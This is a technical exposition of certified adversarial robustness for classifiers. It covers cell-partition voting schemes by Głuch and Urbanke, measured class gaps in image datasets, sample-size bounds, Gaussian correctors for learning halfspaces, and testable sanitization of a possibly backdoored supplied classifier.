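AR(g, t) ≤ 2R(f) + 2S(ε) + (chance of lying within t of a wall).

For cubes the last term is 2d^(3/2) · t/ε. For ball carving it is of order d · t/ε. When the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, it is of order k · t/ε, however large d is.

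The user chooses ε, which involves a trade-off between the two terms that contain it. Larger cells put more of the data far from any wall but are more likely to mix the two classes, which S(ε) measures.

The separation function also makes the theorems easier to judge, because S(2t) is exactly the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can achieve at distance t. We can achieve it by removing a share S(2t) of the data so that the classes are at least 2t apart, then giving every point the class of the nearest remaining input. Moving a remaining input by less than t cannot bring it closer to the other class than to its own. No classifier does better, because if we remove all the inputs on which an attack succeeds, any two remaining inputs of different classes must be at least 2t apart. If they were closer, an attack could move either one to their midpoint, and the classifier would be wrong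 for at least one of them because it assigns the midpoint only one class.

S(ε) in the theorems is the lowest possible adversarial risk at distance ε/2. Głuch and Urbanke correctly describe their result as a bound on g's adversarial error in terms of this optimum, but the bound allows much smaller perturbations against g than against the optimal classifier. If the classes are ε apart, some classifier resists every perturbation shorter than ε/2 on all of the data. For the cube construction with d = 3072, the theorem guarantees protection for 90% of the data, apart from f's own errors, at a distance about 1.7 million times shorter.

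Part of this gap arises because the last term includes every input near a wall, even though crossing a wall does no harm if the cells on both sides have the same answer. If g returns −1 throughout a large region, it may be far more robust there than the theorem guarantees. But the defender would have to prove this for the particular g, since the theorem assumes nothing about which cells share an answer.

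### Data on a low-dimensional surface

The version for low-dimensional data depends on the number N in the ball-carving argument. If the data lie on a curve or surface inside the d-dimensional space, we need centres only there, and far fewer of them fit near any given input.

The usual way to count them is with the doubling dimension. A set has doubling dimension k if 2^k balls of half the radius are always enough to cover the part of the set inside any ball. Halving the radius three times gives a cover of at most 2^(3k) balls of one-eighth the radius, each containing at most one centre. So ln N is at most about 2.1k, a bound that doesn't involve d. An attacker will usually push inputs off the surface, but the balls around the centres extend off it in all directions, so they also cover these perturbed inputs if the centres are slightly closer together.

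This is the only one of the three results in which the cells themselves depend on the data. The defender has to know roughly where the surface lies to place the centres, but not to lay out a grid of cubes.

Głuch and Urbanke illustrate the trade-off in ε with two intersecting circles, one for each class. If the circles have radius 1 and cross at right angles, with the data spread evenly along both, the classes touch at the two crossing points, so no gap separates them and S(ε) is never zero. The way to create a gap of ε that removes the least data is to cut one circle back by ε on both sides of each crossing. This removes a total length of about 4ε out of 4π, so S(ε) ≈ ε/π ≈ 0.32ε for small ε.

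With square cells in the plane, the theorem then gives

AR(g, t) ≤ 2R(f) + 0.64ε + 5.7t/ε.

The right-hand side is smallest when the last two terms are equal, at ε ≈ 3√t, where it equals 2R(f) + 3.8√t. For t = 0.0001, the best cells have a diameter of about 0.03, and the bound is 3.8% even if f makes no errors. The lowest possible adversarial risk is S(2t), or about 0.006%. Because the bound grows with the square root of t, it is worst relative to this optimum when the attack is very small.

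### How far apart are real classes?

The accuracy bound is useful only if S(ε) is small, so the distance between classes in real data limits the size of the cells. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this distance in four standard image collections. They call a data distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. In the terms used here, this means S(2r) = 0.

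For each training and test image, they searched for the nearest training image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ distance with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains selected ImageNet classes in nine groups.

| Dataset | Smallest gap between test and training sets | Smallest gap within the training set | Usual ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
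| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Every gap is more than twice the usual attack distance, so the usual attacks are too small to turn an image of one class into a known image of another. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict on these data. They prove that an r-separated distribution always has a classifier that is perfectly accurate and resists every perturbation up to r. This classifier assigns each input to the class whose support is nearest.

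They also trained networks on the test images. This shows that suitable networks exist, though it isn't a valid measure of performance. On CIFAR-10, such a network classified 99.99% of the test images correctly under attack.

The figures in the table leave out a few images. The researchers removed three of the 73,257 examples in the SVHN training set, two copies of one image with different labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had three duplicate pairs with conflicting labels and two very noisy images. A single such pair violates a strict definition of separation, but the separation function tolerates them. Removing the three SVHN examples is enough for a gap of 0.094, so S(0.094) is at most 0.004% on that training set.

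*OCCAM* (2024), a paper on reducing the cost of image classification, found a similar pattern in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It also reports that real image collections contain few or no wrong labels. When it measured distances between the features that trained networks extract from the images, the classes were again typically separated.

### What the gaps mean for the cells

Głuch and Urbanke's theorems use Euclidean distance. In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) also used it to measure the smallest gap between training images of different classes. The gap was 2.40 on MNIST and 2.83 on CIFAR-10. It was zero on CIFAR-100, so that dataset contains identical images with different labels.

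On CIFAR-10, cells can have a Euclidean diameter of up to 2.83 without mixing the classes of any known images. With shifted cubes and a 10% chance of being near a wall, the guaranteed radius is 2.83 × 3 × 10⁻⁷, or less than one millionth. The smallest change to a stored image, one step in one colour of one pixel, has size 0.004, which is thousands of times larger.

For cubes we can use the ℓ∞ gap directly, because two points in a cube with side 0.21 never differ by more than 0.21 in any pixel value. The cubes can then be about four times as wide as the Euclidean calculation allows. The guaranteed radius rises to 3.4 millionths, still less than a thousandth of a single step.

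Shifted cubes would need a diameter of about 1.7 million to guarantee a Euclidean radius of 0.5 for 90% of the inputs. The space of CIFAR-10 images has a diameter of 55, so nearly all images would fall into one cell and g would return the same class for all of them.

A low-dimensional surface would help, but perhaps not enough. If CIFAR-10 images had a doubling dimension of only 20, the ball-carving bound would give a radius of about 0.0008 with cells of diameter 2.83. That is a thousand times larger than the radius for cubes, but only a fifth of one step in one pixel.

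The cells could instead be placed in a network's feature space, which has fewer dimensions and groups the classes more neatly, but the guarantee would then cover distances between features, not changes to the image. The attacker changes pixels, and a small change to the pixels can move the features a long way. Park and colleagues classified CIFAR-10 images by the nearest training image in the feature space of an ordinarily trained network. This was right for 93% of clean images and for none of the attacked ones, although the attack changed no pixel value by more than 8/255.

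### Doubts about the measured gaps

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a gap between the images in a collection is not the same as a gap between the classes. Their theorem is about the supports of the distribution, but they measured finite samples. They argue that very close images of different classes must be rare if they exist, because the test sets contain none.

That argument is weaker than it looks in high dimensions. If a separate coin toss decided the true class of every possible image, the two classes would be completely intermingled, so S(ε) would be about one half for any ε and no classifier could be robust. Yet random points in a high-dimensional space are so far apart that in a sample of 50,000 images of random static, with 3072 values each, the smallest ℓ∞ gap between the classes would be about 0.92, which is larger than the gap on MNIST. Photographs are not random static,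 and the known gaps may well reflect a real separation, but a large gap in a sample cannot establish it.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, assume the opposite, that the classes overlap. Their example is a picture that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. Even the best possible classifier sometimes errs on such images, and the average of these unavoidable errors is called the Bayes error. A classifier that is robust at an input must give the same answer at all nearby points. In effect, this blurs each class over its surroundings, so the classes overlap more and the unavoidable error grows.

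For CIFAR-10 they calculate that no method can correctly certify more than 67.49% of inputs; the best method in 2023 certified 62.84%. If they are right, S at the corresponding distance is at least 32.5%, and the term 2S(ε) alone would allow g to err on 65% of the data. The accuracy bound would be almost useless on CIFAR-10 for cells of that size.

Their cap depends on an estimate of how likely each class is at each input, which is difficult to make in 3072 dimensions. The cap also applies to images in general, so it does not contradict the result of Yang and colleagues, who trained a network on the test set and had to fit only those 10,000 images. The accuracy bound is hard to rely on because S(ε) could be close to zero or close to a third, and we cannot tell which from the data.

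Park and colleagues object on different grounds. They accept that the classes are separated but show that each class is spread over distances much larger than the gap between classes. On CIFAR-10, two images of the same class can be more than 46 apart in Euclidean distance, while the smallest gap between classes is 2.83. Giving each test image the label of its nearest training image produces the correct label for only 35% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 97% for MNIST. They conclude that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is inherent in the input space.

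For 65% of CIFAR-10 test images, the nearest training image belongs to a different class. If we enlarge a cell around one of these test images until it includes a second image to vote with, the cell will already mix two classes. This does not refute Yang and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the classifier has access to the full support of each class, not just 50,000 examples. It also does not affect the accuracy bound, where the votes come from f rather than from the labels of neighbouring images.

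The measured gap is also a poor guide to the best setting. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) tested whether the gap predicts how much noise to add in training. On two-dimensional data, the best overall accuracy came with about twice the noise level derived from the gap, and on CIFAR-10 with less than a fifth of that level. Treating the gap as an upper limit on the size of a cell is safer than using it as a recommended value.

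Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) set the cell size this way in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, which presents a method for estimating how often a classifier fails. In their main example, the inputs are points in a square with side 1. The smallest distance between points with different labels is 0.004013, so they divide the square into 250 × 250 cells with side 0.004. They state their assumptions that a gap really does separate the classes and that the data are sufficient to estimate it. As a precaution, they count any cell in which they observe two classes as a complete failure.

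In two dimensions this produces a manageable 62,500 cells. For CIFAR-10, cubes with side 0.21 would divide the space of images into about 5^3072 cells, but the training set has only 50,000 images.

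## Keeping the accuracy bound with unlabelled samples or assumptions about the data

With 50,000 images and about 5^3072 cells, almost every cell is empty, so the vote in the accuracy bound needs a substitute for the data distribution. This could be a much larger sample of unlabelled real inputs or an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

### Voting with unlabelled inputs

Głuch and Urbanke call their sampling procedure Scheme A. It has four steps.

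1. Draw the random partition and keep it.
2. Collect unlabelled inputs from the data distribution and find the cell of each one. For shifted cubes, we subtract the shift, divide each coordinate by the side of a cube and round down. The resulting list of integers identifies the cell.
3. Run f on the inputs in each cell and count its answers.
4. Store the most common answer for each cell.

To classify a new input, g looks up the answer stored for its cell, without running f. Scheme A runs f only on real inputs, so f's answers off the support, which ruined the Gaussian vote in the two-disc example, do not affect g.

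With cubes and a hash table, the lookup takes about the same time however many cells there are. In ball carving, the sample also supplies the centres. We go through the inputs and keep each one that is at least ε/4 away from all those already kept. The centres therefore lie where the data lie, and the guarantee improves automatically if the data are low-dimensional, even if nobody knows the dimension. But ball carving is slower, because building the table takes time proportional to the square of the number of centres, and classifying an input can require comparing it with every centre. With a million centres and d = 3072, that is about three billion multiplications per input. Głuch and Urbanke suggest that locality-sensitive hashing, a technique for finding nearby points quickly, might limit the search to centres close to the input.

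### How large must the sample be?

Suppose the classes are at least ε apart, so that all the data in a cell belong to one class. The cells where f errs on at least 40% of the data hold at most R(f)/0.4, or 2.5R(f), of all the data, and we count all the data in them as errors. In every other cell f is right on more than 60% of the data, so the stored answer is wrong only if the sample there is unrepresentative. If s sampled inputs fall in the cell, the chance of this is at most e^(−0.02s) by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average.

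Some cells hold so little data that even a large sample may miss them. Głuch and Urbanke count all the data in a cell as errors if the cell holds less than R(f)/Q of the data, where Q is the number of cells. Together, these cells hold less than R(f) of the data. The sampled version of g then errs on at most 3.5R(f) of the data, compared with 2R(f) for the exact vote. If the classes are closer together than ε, the bound rises by 2.5S(ε).

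Głuch and Urbanke ask for a number of votes proportional to ln Q in each remaining cell, so that all the cells are likely to come out right together. The sample size follows from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to obtain every item in a set. Here the rarest item has probability R(f)/Q and we want about ln Q copies of each, which takes on the order of

(Q/R(f)) · ln(Q/R(f)) + (Q/R(f)) · ln Q · ln ln(Q/R(f))

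inputs. With a million cells and a risk of 1%, Q/R(f) is 100 million. The part of the formula before the plus sign comes to 1.8 billion and the part after it to 4.0 billion, so we need roughly six billion inputs before constant factors. The constants are not small. If we use Hoeffding's inequality and want a 90% chance that no remaining cell gets the wrong answer, we need 81 billion.

We can get by with fewer, because a few wrong cells do little harm if they hold little data. Consider a cell with a share p of the data. After n draws, the chance that its stored answer is wrong is at most e^(−0.0198np), so it adds at most p · e^(−0.0198np) to the expected error. Whatever p is, this never exceeds 18.6/n. Over all cells, the sampling error is therefore at most 18.6Q/n on average, and holding it to R(f) takes

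n = 18.6 · Q/R(f)

inputs.

| Requirement (a million cells, 1% risk) | Unlabelled inputs |
|---|---|
| Głuch and Urbanke's formula without its constants | 5.9 billion |
| 90% chance that no cell above the cutoff gets the wrong answer | 81 billion |
| Wrongly decided cells hold 1% of the data on average | 1.9 billion |
| The same, with the data spread evenly over the cells | 0.23 billion |

By the same formula, 50,000 images are enough for about 27 cells at a risk of 1%. This is a worst case, and Q needs to include only the cells that real inputs can reach, which may be a tiny fraction of the grid. Still, a partition fine enough to separate the classes of CIFAR-10 would probably put most images in cells of their own.

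A more accurate f needs a larger sample because the bound guarantees an error proportional to R(f), so the target is stricter when R(f) is smaller. If you accept an extra error of 1% whatever the risk of f, you can replace R(f) with 1% in the formula.

### Cells that the sample missed

A cell that received no inputs has no stored answer, but this makes little difference to the theorem. An attacker cannot push a padded input out of its own cell, and the bound already counts every unpadded input as lost. The only added loss comes from real inputs that fall in empty cells without an attack. After n draws, the empty cells hold on average at most Q/(2.72n) of the data, or 0.02% with a million cells and 1.9 billion inputs.

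What g does in an empty cell matters more in practice, because an attacker can often push a real input into one. Returning f(x) brings back the weakness we were trying to remove, such as the one at the rim of the left disc in the two-disc example. If g instead refuses to answer in empty cells, the attacker can cause a refusal but not a wrong answer, though g will also refuse some genuine inputs. A third choice is to copy the answer of the nearest cell that has one. For the two discs this gives almost exactly the ideal split along the vertical axis, but the theorem does not guarantee such a good result in general. The same choice arises with ball carving when an attacked input lies too far from every centre to belong to any cell.

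We can hold back some unlabelled inputs from the vote and use them to test the partition. The share that lands in empty cells estimates how often g will have to refuse. The share that lies within the attack distance of a wall shows how good this partition is. The theorems bound only the average over random partitions, and by Markov's inequality up to half of all partitions could be twice as bad as that average, so it makes sense to measure the partition and draw another if the result is poor.

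### When the attacker does not know the partition

The theorems so far protect against an attacker who knows where the walls are. Głuch and Urbanke also consider an oblivious attacker, who knows f and the algorithm but not the random choices behind the partition. This attacker must choose one perturbed input without knowing whether it lies across a wall, so only x and that input need to lie in the same cell, not the whole ball around x.

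Shifted cubes show how much this helps. If the attacker moves an input by δ, the chance of crossing a wall in coordinate i is |δᵢ| divided by the side of the cube. For a move of length t, these chances add up to at most d · t/ε, whereas the chance that the ball of radius t touches a wall could be as high as 2d^(3/2) · t/ε. Głuch and Urbanke use a different random partition, for which the chance of separating two points is only of the order of √d · t/ε, compared with d · t/ε for ball carving against an attacker who knows the partition. The same guarantee therefore covers perturbations √d times as large, which is a factor of 55 at d = 3072. With CIFAR-10 cells of diameter 2.83, a 10% chance of crossing a wall corresponds to a distance of about 0.005 if the hidden constant is 1, slightly more than one step in one colour of one pixel.

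The partition has to remain unknown, but each answer reveals something about it, so Głuch and Urbanke redraw it after every query. If we redraw it only after every k queries, the protected distance shrinks by a factor of k, and at d = 3072 the whole gain is lost once k reaches 55. Redrawing also takes a lot of computation under Scheme A, because a new partition puts the sampled inputs into new cells and we have to go through the sample again to find those that now vote with x. A sample of 1.9 billion CIFAR-10-sized images takes up nearly six terabytes.

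The guarantee also applies to each attempt separately. If an attacker has a 10% chance of success per attempt and can try ten times, with a fresh partition each time, the chance of at least one success is about 65%. The oblivious model therefore suits a system that limits repeated attempts, such as one that blocks an account after a few suspicious queries.

### When does a Gaussian vote keep the accuracy of f?

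Gaussian averaging has no accuracy bound in general, but it does have one when f satisfies a condition that we can measure on unlabelled data. The condition comes from Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*. They define the local noise sensitivity of f at x as the chance that Gaussian noise changes its answer,

φ(x) = P[ f(x + noise) ≠ f(x) ].

The noise sensitivity of f is the average of φ over the data. An input x is isolated if φ(x) is above a high threshold, such as 0.8, which means that f gives nearly everything around x the opposite answer to x.

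Their local corrector estimates φ(x) by sampling noise and reverses f's prediction if x is isolated. With two classes, this is almost the same as the Gaussian majority vote, which reverses f's prediction whenever φ(x) is above one half. The corrector reverses predictions slightly less often.

The corrector makes the classifier robust around any input x with φ(x) below 0.1. At least 90% of the noisy copies of such an x get the answer f(x). By the worst-case formula for Gaussian smoothing, at least a share Φ(1.28 − r/σ) of the noisy copies of any point z within distance r of x also get that answer, where σ is the noise level. This share is more than 80% if σ is at least 2.3r. If f(z) differs from f(x), more than 80% of the noisy copies of z therefore disagree with f(z), so z is isolated and the corrector changes its answer to f(x). All points within distance r of x then have the same answer.

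It remains to count the inputs with φ(x) of 0.1 or more. If the noise sensitivity of f is α, these inputs make up at most 10α of the data, since otherwise the average would exceed α. The corrected g therefore has a boundary volume of at most 10α. Boundary volume is the probability that a real input lies within r of a point with a different answer, and it is the term that we add to R(g) to bound the adversarial risk. The corrector changes f only at isolated inputs, so g disagrees with f on a share of the data no larger than the share that is isolated. (Estimating φ by sampling adds a small error to both bounds.)

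None of this depends on the shape of the data distribution. On real inputs, we need f to be rarely sensitive to noise and even more rarely isolated. The classifier f in the two-disc example fails this test at σ = 1, because it classifies at least 61% of the noisy copies of every point in the left disc as +1.

This reasoning gives a practical check for any smoothed classifier. Smoothing can introduce a new error only where g disagrees with f, so for every data distribution

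R(g) ≤ R(f) + P[ g(X) ≠ f(X) ].

We can estimate the last term without labels. If f and g disagree on 2% of 10,000 unlabelled inputs, with 95% confidence they disagree on no more than 3.2% of the data. Adding the share of inputs without a certificate at distance r gives a bound on the adversarial risk. This takes a sample more than 100,000 times smaller than the one in the Scheme A example, but we can't guarantee in advance that the result will be good. For the two discs with large σ, the estimate correctly shows that g may be wrong on half of the data.

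### Learning a flat boundary

Lange and Vasilyan built the corrector for a different problem, in which the defender has labelled examples but no f. They want to learn a classifier that is nearly as accurate and robust as the best halfspace (a classifier with a flat boundary). This is easier than the general problem because halfspaces are already robust. If every coordinate of the data is an independent standard Gaussian, the share of the data within r of a flat boundary is at most about 0.8r, however large d is.

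They assume that the data distribution is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is concave. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on convex regions are log-concave. They also assume that the data have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, with tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian.

Log-concavity is a strong requirement because the density halfway between two points must be at least as high as the lower of the densities at those points. The two discs violate it because no data lie between them. Photographs surely violate it too, since averaging a photograph of a cat with one of a truck gives a double exposure, which real collections hardly ever contain.

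Finding the best halfspace is hard when no halfspace fits the labels perfectly. The fastest known method fits a polynomial of degree about 1/ε² and returns its sign, where ε is now the error we allow beyond that of the best halfspace. The resulting classifier is accurate but can be fragile. For example, let f return the sign of the product of 100 coordinates. Its output changes whenever one of them changes sign, and about 55% of standard Gaussian inputs have at least one of them within 0.01 of zero.

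Lange and Vasilyan add conditions to the fit that limit the polynomial's noise sensitivity and the share of isolated inputs. A halfspace meets these conditions easily. At any point, at least half of the noise stays on the same side of a flat boundary, so no input is isolated. Some polynomial closely approximates the best halfspace, so the conditions still allow a good solution. Lange and Vasilyan then turn the polynomial into a classifier by comparing its value with a cutoff, and finally apply the corrector. There may be no single cutoff that is good for both accuracy and robustness, so they divide the space into four parallel strips and use a different cutoff in each.

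The final classifier errs on at most opt + O(ε) of the data, where opt is the error of the best halfspace, and its boundary volume is O(r + ε). Unlike in the guarantees for cells, the radius doesn't shrink as d grows. However, the running time and the number of labelled examples are both about d^(1/ε²), ignoring logarithms in the exponent. With ε = 0.1 and d = 3072 that is 3072^100, or about 10^349, so nobody can run the algorithm on images. The corrector takes far less computation if each call is allowed a small independent chance of failure. The number of queries it makes to f is then proportional to 1/ε², and f doesn't have to be a polynomial.

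### A band too thin for the corrector

The corrector works for halfspaces because they have no isolated inputs. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) show in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* how it fails for slightly more complicated classifiers. For example, the true class might be +1 between two parallel flat boundaries r/100 apart and −1 everywhere else. Noise on the scale of r nearly always carries a point out of this band, so every input in the band is isolated. The corrector reverses their labels and so returns −1 everywhere.

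A band this thin holds at most 0.004r of the data, but even that matters if we want ε to be much smaller than r. The corrector can also erase wider bands. With σ = 2.3r and a threshold of 0.8, it erases every band narrower than about 1.2r. At r = 0.1, such a band can hold 4.6% of standard Gaussian data.

The band is a robust classifier by the usual measure, because its boundary volume at distance r is at most about 1.6r, twice that of a single flat boundary. It is also perfectly accurate, but the corrector cannot return it. This is a mild form of the two-disc problem, but restricting the vote to real inputs would not help here, because Gaussian data fill the space on both sides of the band.

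### Any robust classifier, if the data are Gaussian

Lange and colleagues replace the corrector with a method that can compete with every robust classifier. They say that a classifier has boundary profile K if its boundary volume at distance r is at most Kr for all r. If the data follow the standard Gaussian distribution, their algorithm learns from labelled examples a classifier h with

- error at most opt_K + O(ε), where opt_K is the lowest error of any classifier with boundary profile K
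- boundary volume at most O(Kr) at the chosen distance r.

The running time is about d^(K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴), again without logarithms in the exponent. When Kr is no larger than about ε, this reduces to d^(K²/ε²). That nearly matches a known lower bound for a broad family of algorithms that need not produce a robust classifier, so requiring robustness adds almost nothing to the running time in this range. Since the guarantee is empty for r above 1/K, the exponent never exceeds about K²/ε⁴, which gives the running times below.

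| Classifiers to compete with | Boundary profile K | Running time at most about |
|---|---|---|
| Balls | constant | d^(1/ε⁴) |
| Intersections of m halfspaces | of order √(log m) | d^(log m/ε⁴) |
| Any combination of m halfspaces | of order m | d^(m²/ε⁴) |
| Convex sets | of order d^(1/4) | d^(√d/ε⁴) |

The method also starts by fitting a polynomial P to the labels, but it directly limits how much P can vary within distance r of a typical input. Computing the maximum and minimum of a polynomial on a ball is intractable in general, so Lange and colleagues give the polynomial an extra variable a, making it Q(x, a). When a = 0, Q equals the prediction at x. When a = r, it should be at least as large as every prediction within r of x, and when a = −r, it should be no larger than any of them.

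To enforce this, they require Q to increase with a at least as fast as it can change when x moves,

‖∇ₓQ‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

Suppose that y lies within r of x. Along the straight line from (y, 0) to (x, r), moving from y to x can lower Q, but raising a by r makes up for the loss, so Q(y, 0) ≤ Q(x, r). Similarly, the line from (y, 0) to (x, −r) gives Q(x, −r) ≤ Q(y, 0). The interval from Q(x, −r) to Q(x, r) therefore contains the prediction at every point within r of x.

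The classifier h then returns one class where Q(x, 0) is at least a cutoff θ, and the other class elsewhere. An attacker can change the answer at x only if θ lies inside the interval for x. If θ is chosen at random between 0 and 1, the probability of this is at most the length of the interval. The algorithm therefore minimises the prediction error while keeping the average length below a constant times Kr. Both requirements are convex, so the search is feasible. As with the halfspaces, a single cutoff may not make the classifier both accurate and robust, so the final classifier uses three cutoffs in different strips of the space.

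In the actual algorithm, the condition on Q holds only approximately and on average. Lange and colleagues therefore smooth Q with Gaussian noise. The intervals, widened slightly at each end, are then valid for all but a small share of the data. They choose the noise level to suit the accuracy target, with σ proportional to ε/K, so the smoothing adds an error of only about ε. This preserves the thin band if ε is small compared with the share of the data in the band.

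The algorithm can also repair a given f without any real inputs. We draw standard Gaussian points, label them with f and learn a replacement h. If some classifier with boundary profile K disagrees with f on a share q of the data, h disagrees with f on at most q + O(ε), so its risk is at most R(f) + q + O(ε). This accuracy bound requires access only to f, but it makes the strong assumption that the data are Gaussian. Lange and colleagues extend the theorem to strongly log-concave distributions, provided a result about polynomial approximation holds for them. The running time is still far too long for images, even with K = 1 and ε = 0.1.

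### Testable sanitization

The assumption about the data is unnecessary if f is supposed to be robust already. Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry*. Their example is a bank that buys a classifier for loan applications from an outside company. The classifier performs well, but applicants might alter their applications slightly to get a different decision, possibly with help from the company, which could have planted a backdoor.

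The bank cannot simply test for robustness. A classifier's weak spots may be tiny regions where its answer changes. Real inputs almost never fall in these regions, but many may lie close to one. Lange and colleagues cite a proof that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

Testable sanitization gives the algorithm another way out. It receives samples from the data distribution and can query f at any point. The supplier claims that f has a small boundary volume at distance r. The algorithm must then do one of two things:

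- reject f, which it may do only if the claim is false
- return a classifier f′ that is close to f and has a small boundary volume.

In the two-disc example, f has a boundary volume of 9.5% at distance 0.1. If a supplier claimed that the volume was only 1%, the algorithm would be correct to either reject f or repair it. It must never return a fragile classifier as though it were safe, or reject an f that is as robust as the supplier claims.

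According to Lange and colleagues, Zampetakis and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can do this for every data distribution, but f′ is robust only at a distance about √d times smaller than r. They also prove that no method can avoid this loss in general, apart from logarithmic factors. At d = 3072 and r = 0.5, the guarantee would cover only perturbations of up to about 0.009, equivalent to changing one colour value of one pixel by a little over two steps.

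The theorem bounds the disagreement between f′ and f in terms of the claimed boundary volume. If the claimed volume is 1%, f′ may differ from f on roughly 1% of the data, and its risk may exceed R(f) by the same amount. Keeping f′ closer to f requires further assumptions about the regularity of the boundary and a limit on r.

Sanitization loses a factor of √d, and ball carving loses a factor of d against an attacker who knows the partition, but these factors can't be compared directly because they apply to different distances. Głuch and Urbanke's factor for ball carving applies to the gap between the classes, and f must be accurate but need not be robust. Sanitization's factor applies to the distance at which f is already robust for most inputs. If f lacks this robustness, as is typical of networks with ordinary training, the algorithm may reject it, leaving the user with no classifier.

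Access to f makes a result for all distributions possible. Lange and colleagues point out that learning a robust classifier from labelled examples alone can take exponentially many examples. They describe data made up of exponentially many points, all far apart, each with an arbitrary class. Every point is safe from small perturbations, but knowing the class of one doesn't help predict the class of another, so a learner has to see nearly all of them. Scheme A has the same difficulty, because each point would need its own cell and its own votes. A sanitizer can query f near the input it receives, so it never has to store an answer for every point in advance.

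## Replacing the data with a uniform distribution

Sanitization works for every data distribution partly because it can query f at any point, including points where no real input falls. Głuch and Urbanke's second procedure, Scheme B, also relies on this, and it needs no sample of the data. It keeps the fixed cells and the single answer per cell, but takes each vote over points drawn uniformly from the cell. Głuch and Urbanke suggest it for partitions with so many cells that Scheme A would need an enormous sample.

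### Drawing points from a cube

With shifted cubes, we find the cell of an input x as in Scheme A. We then create each voting point by choosing a random value between the cell's two walls in each coordinate. The base classifier f labels these points, and g returns the most common label.

The number of points we need per cell grows only logarithmically with the number of cells. Suppose f gives one class to at least 60% of the volume of each cell. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority vote over s random points from a cell picks the wrong class with probability at most e^(−0.02s). With a million cells, 921 points per cell keep the chance of any error below 1%. For the 5^3072 cells of the CIFAR-10 grid, about 250,000 points per cell are enough. We can usually use far fewer, because we only need to sample the cells that someone queries. A system that will answer a billion queries needs about 1,270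 points for each new cell.

### Drawing points from a carved ball

Ball carving needs centres near the data. Scheme B has no sample to take them from, so Głuch and Urbanke use queries as centres. Whenever a query lies at least ε/4 from every existing centre, it becomes a new centre, and the system draws a new random order for all of them. The partition is final once a run of queries with length proportional to 1/R(f) has produced no new centre. Until then, g can change with every new centre, so its certificates don't hold. The procedure also assumes that the queries are real inputs. An attacker who submits arbitrary points can keep adding centres and prevent the partition from ever becoming final.

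A carved cell is a ball with pieces missing where earlier balls overlap it. Głuch and Urbanke suggest sampling from it with hit-and-run, a random walk that starts at the query. At each step, the walk takes a line through its current position in a random direction and jumps to a random point on that line within the cell. After enough steps, its position is almost uniformly distributed. The printed rule picks a point anywhere between the two outermost places where the line meets the cell, so the walk may land in a missing piece. It should choose only from the parts of the line inside the cell.

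Zhang (2026) proves in *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk* that roughly d² steps are enough for a convex body scaled to have equal variance in every direction. At d = 3072 that is about nine million steps, before constants and logarithms. The theorem also requires a warm start, meaning a starting point drawn from a distribution whose density is at most a fixed multiple of the uniform density. A single query is not a warm start, but an older result by Lovász and Vempala covers single starting points, with a number of steps polynomial in d.

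Neither result covers carved cells, which are generally not convex. *Hit-and-Run for Sampling and Planning in Non-Convex Spaces* (2016) extends the theory to sets obtained by smoothly deforming a convex set without changing volumes. A carved cell may not be such a set, because it can be in separate pieces, and a continuous deformation of a convex set is always in one piece. In the plane, for example, two earlier discs that overlap in the middle of a third can cut it in two.

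In high dimensions, we can instead draw points from the whole ball and discard any that fall in an earlier one, which is much simpler than hit-and-run. This works because the balls barely overlap. Their centres are at least ε/4 apart and their radii are at most ε/2, so two balls share at most (15/16)^(d/2) of their volume, which is about 10⁻⁴³ at d = 3072. Even a million earlier balls would remove a negligible part of the ball. To draw a point from a ball, we use one Gaussian vector to set the direction and one random number to set the distance from the centre. Hit-and-run is useful mainly in low dimensions, where the earlier balls may leave very little of the ball.

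### Why the answers must be stored

Głuch and Urbanke store the answer for each cell so that later queries in the same cell need only a lookup. The certificate also requires this storage, because if we repeated the vote for every query, two inputs in the same cell could get different answers by chance. Suppose f assigns one class to 51% of a cell and another to 49%. Two separate votes with 921 points each would disagree about 40% of the time, so an attacker could change the answer by moving x slightly, or just by submitting it again. Storing the first result makes g constant on the cell, even if that result was wrong.

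The store grows with the number of cells queried, and all servers must share it. A defender can avoid needing a store by applying a fixed pseudorandom function to the cell's list of integers to generate the random points. Every query in the cell then uses the same points and gets the same answer.

With hit-and-run, a cell's stored answer may also depend on the first query made there. The walk starts at that query, and if it stops too early, its points are still close to the start, so an attacker who queries the cell first can influence the vote. Starting at the cell's centre doesn't always solve this, because that point may belong to an earlier ball's cell.

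### What remains of the guarantee

The certificate survives intact, because the distance from x to the edge of its cell does not depend on how we chose the cell's answer. For a carved cell with centre u and balls of radius ρ, this distance is the smaller of

- ρ − ‖x − u‖, the distance to the surface of the cell's own ball
- ‖x − w‖ − ρ, the distance to the nearest earlier ball, whose centre is w.

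The calculations of how many inputs lie close to a wall also still hold, so on average over the random partition

AR(g, t) ≤ R(g) + (chance of lying within t of a wall).

With a uniform distribution, we lose the limit on R(g). A uniform vote gives the wrong class if f is wrong on more than half of the cell's volume, and R(f) does not constrain f where no data fall. For example, suppose f returns the true class on the support of the data and the opposite class everywhere else. If the support fills less than half of every cell, R(f) is 0 and R(g) is 1.

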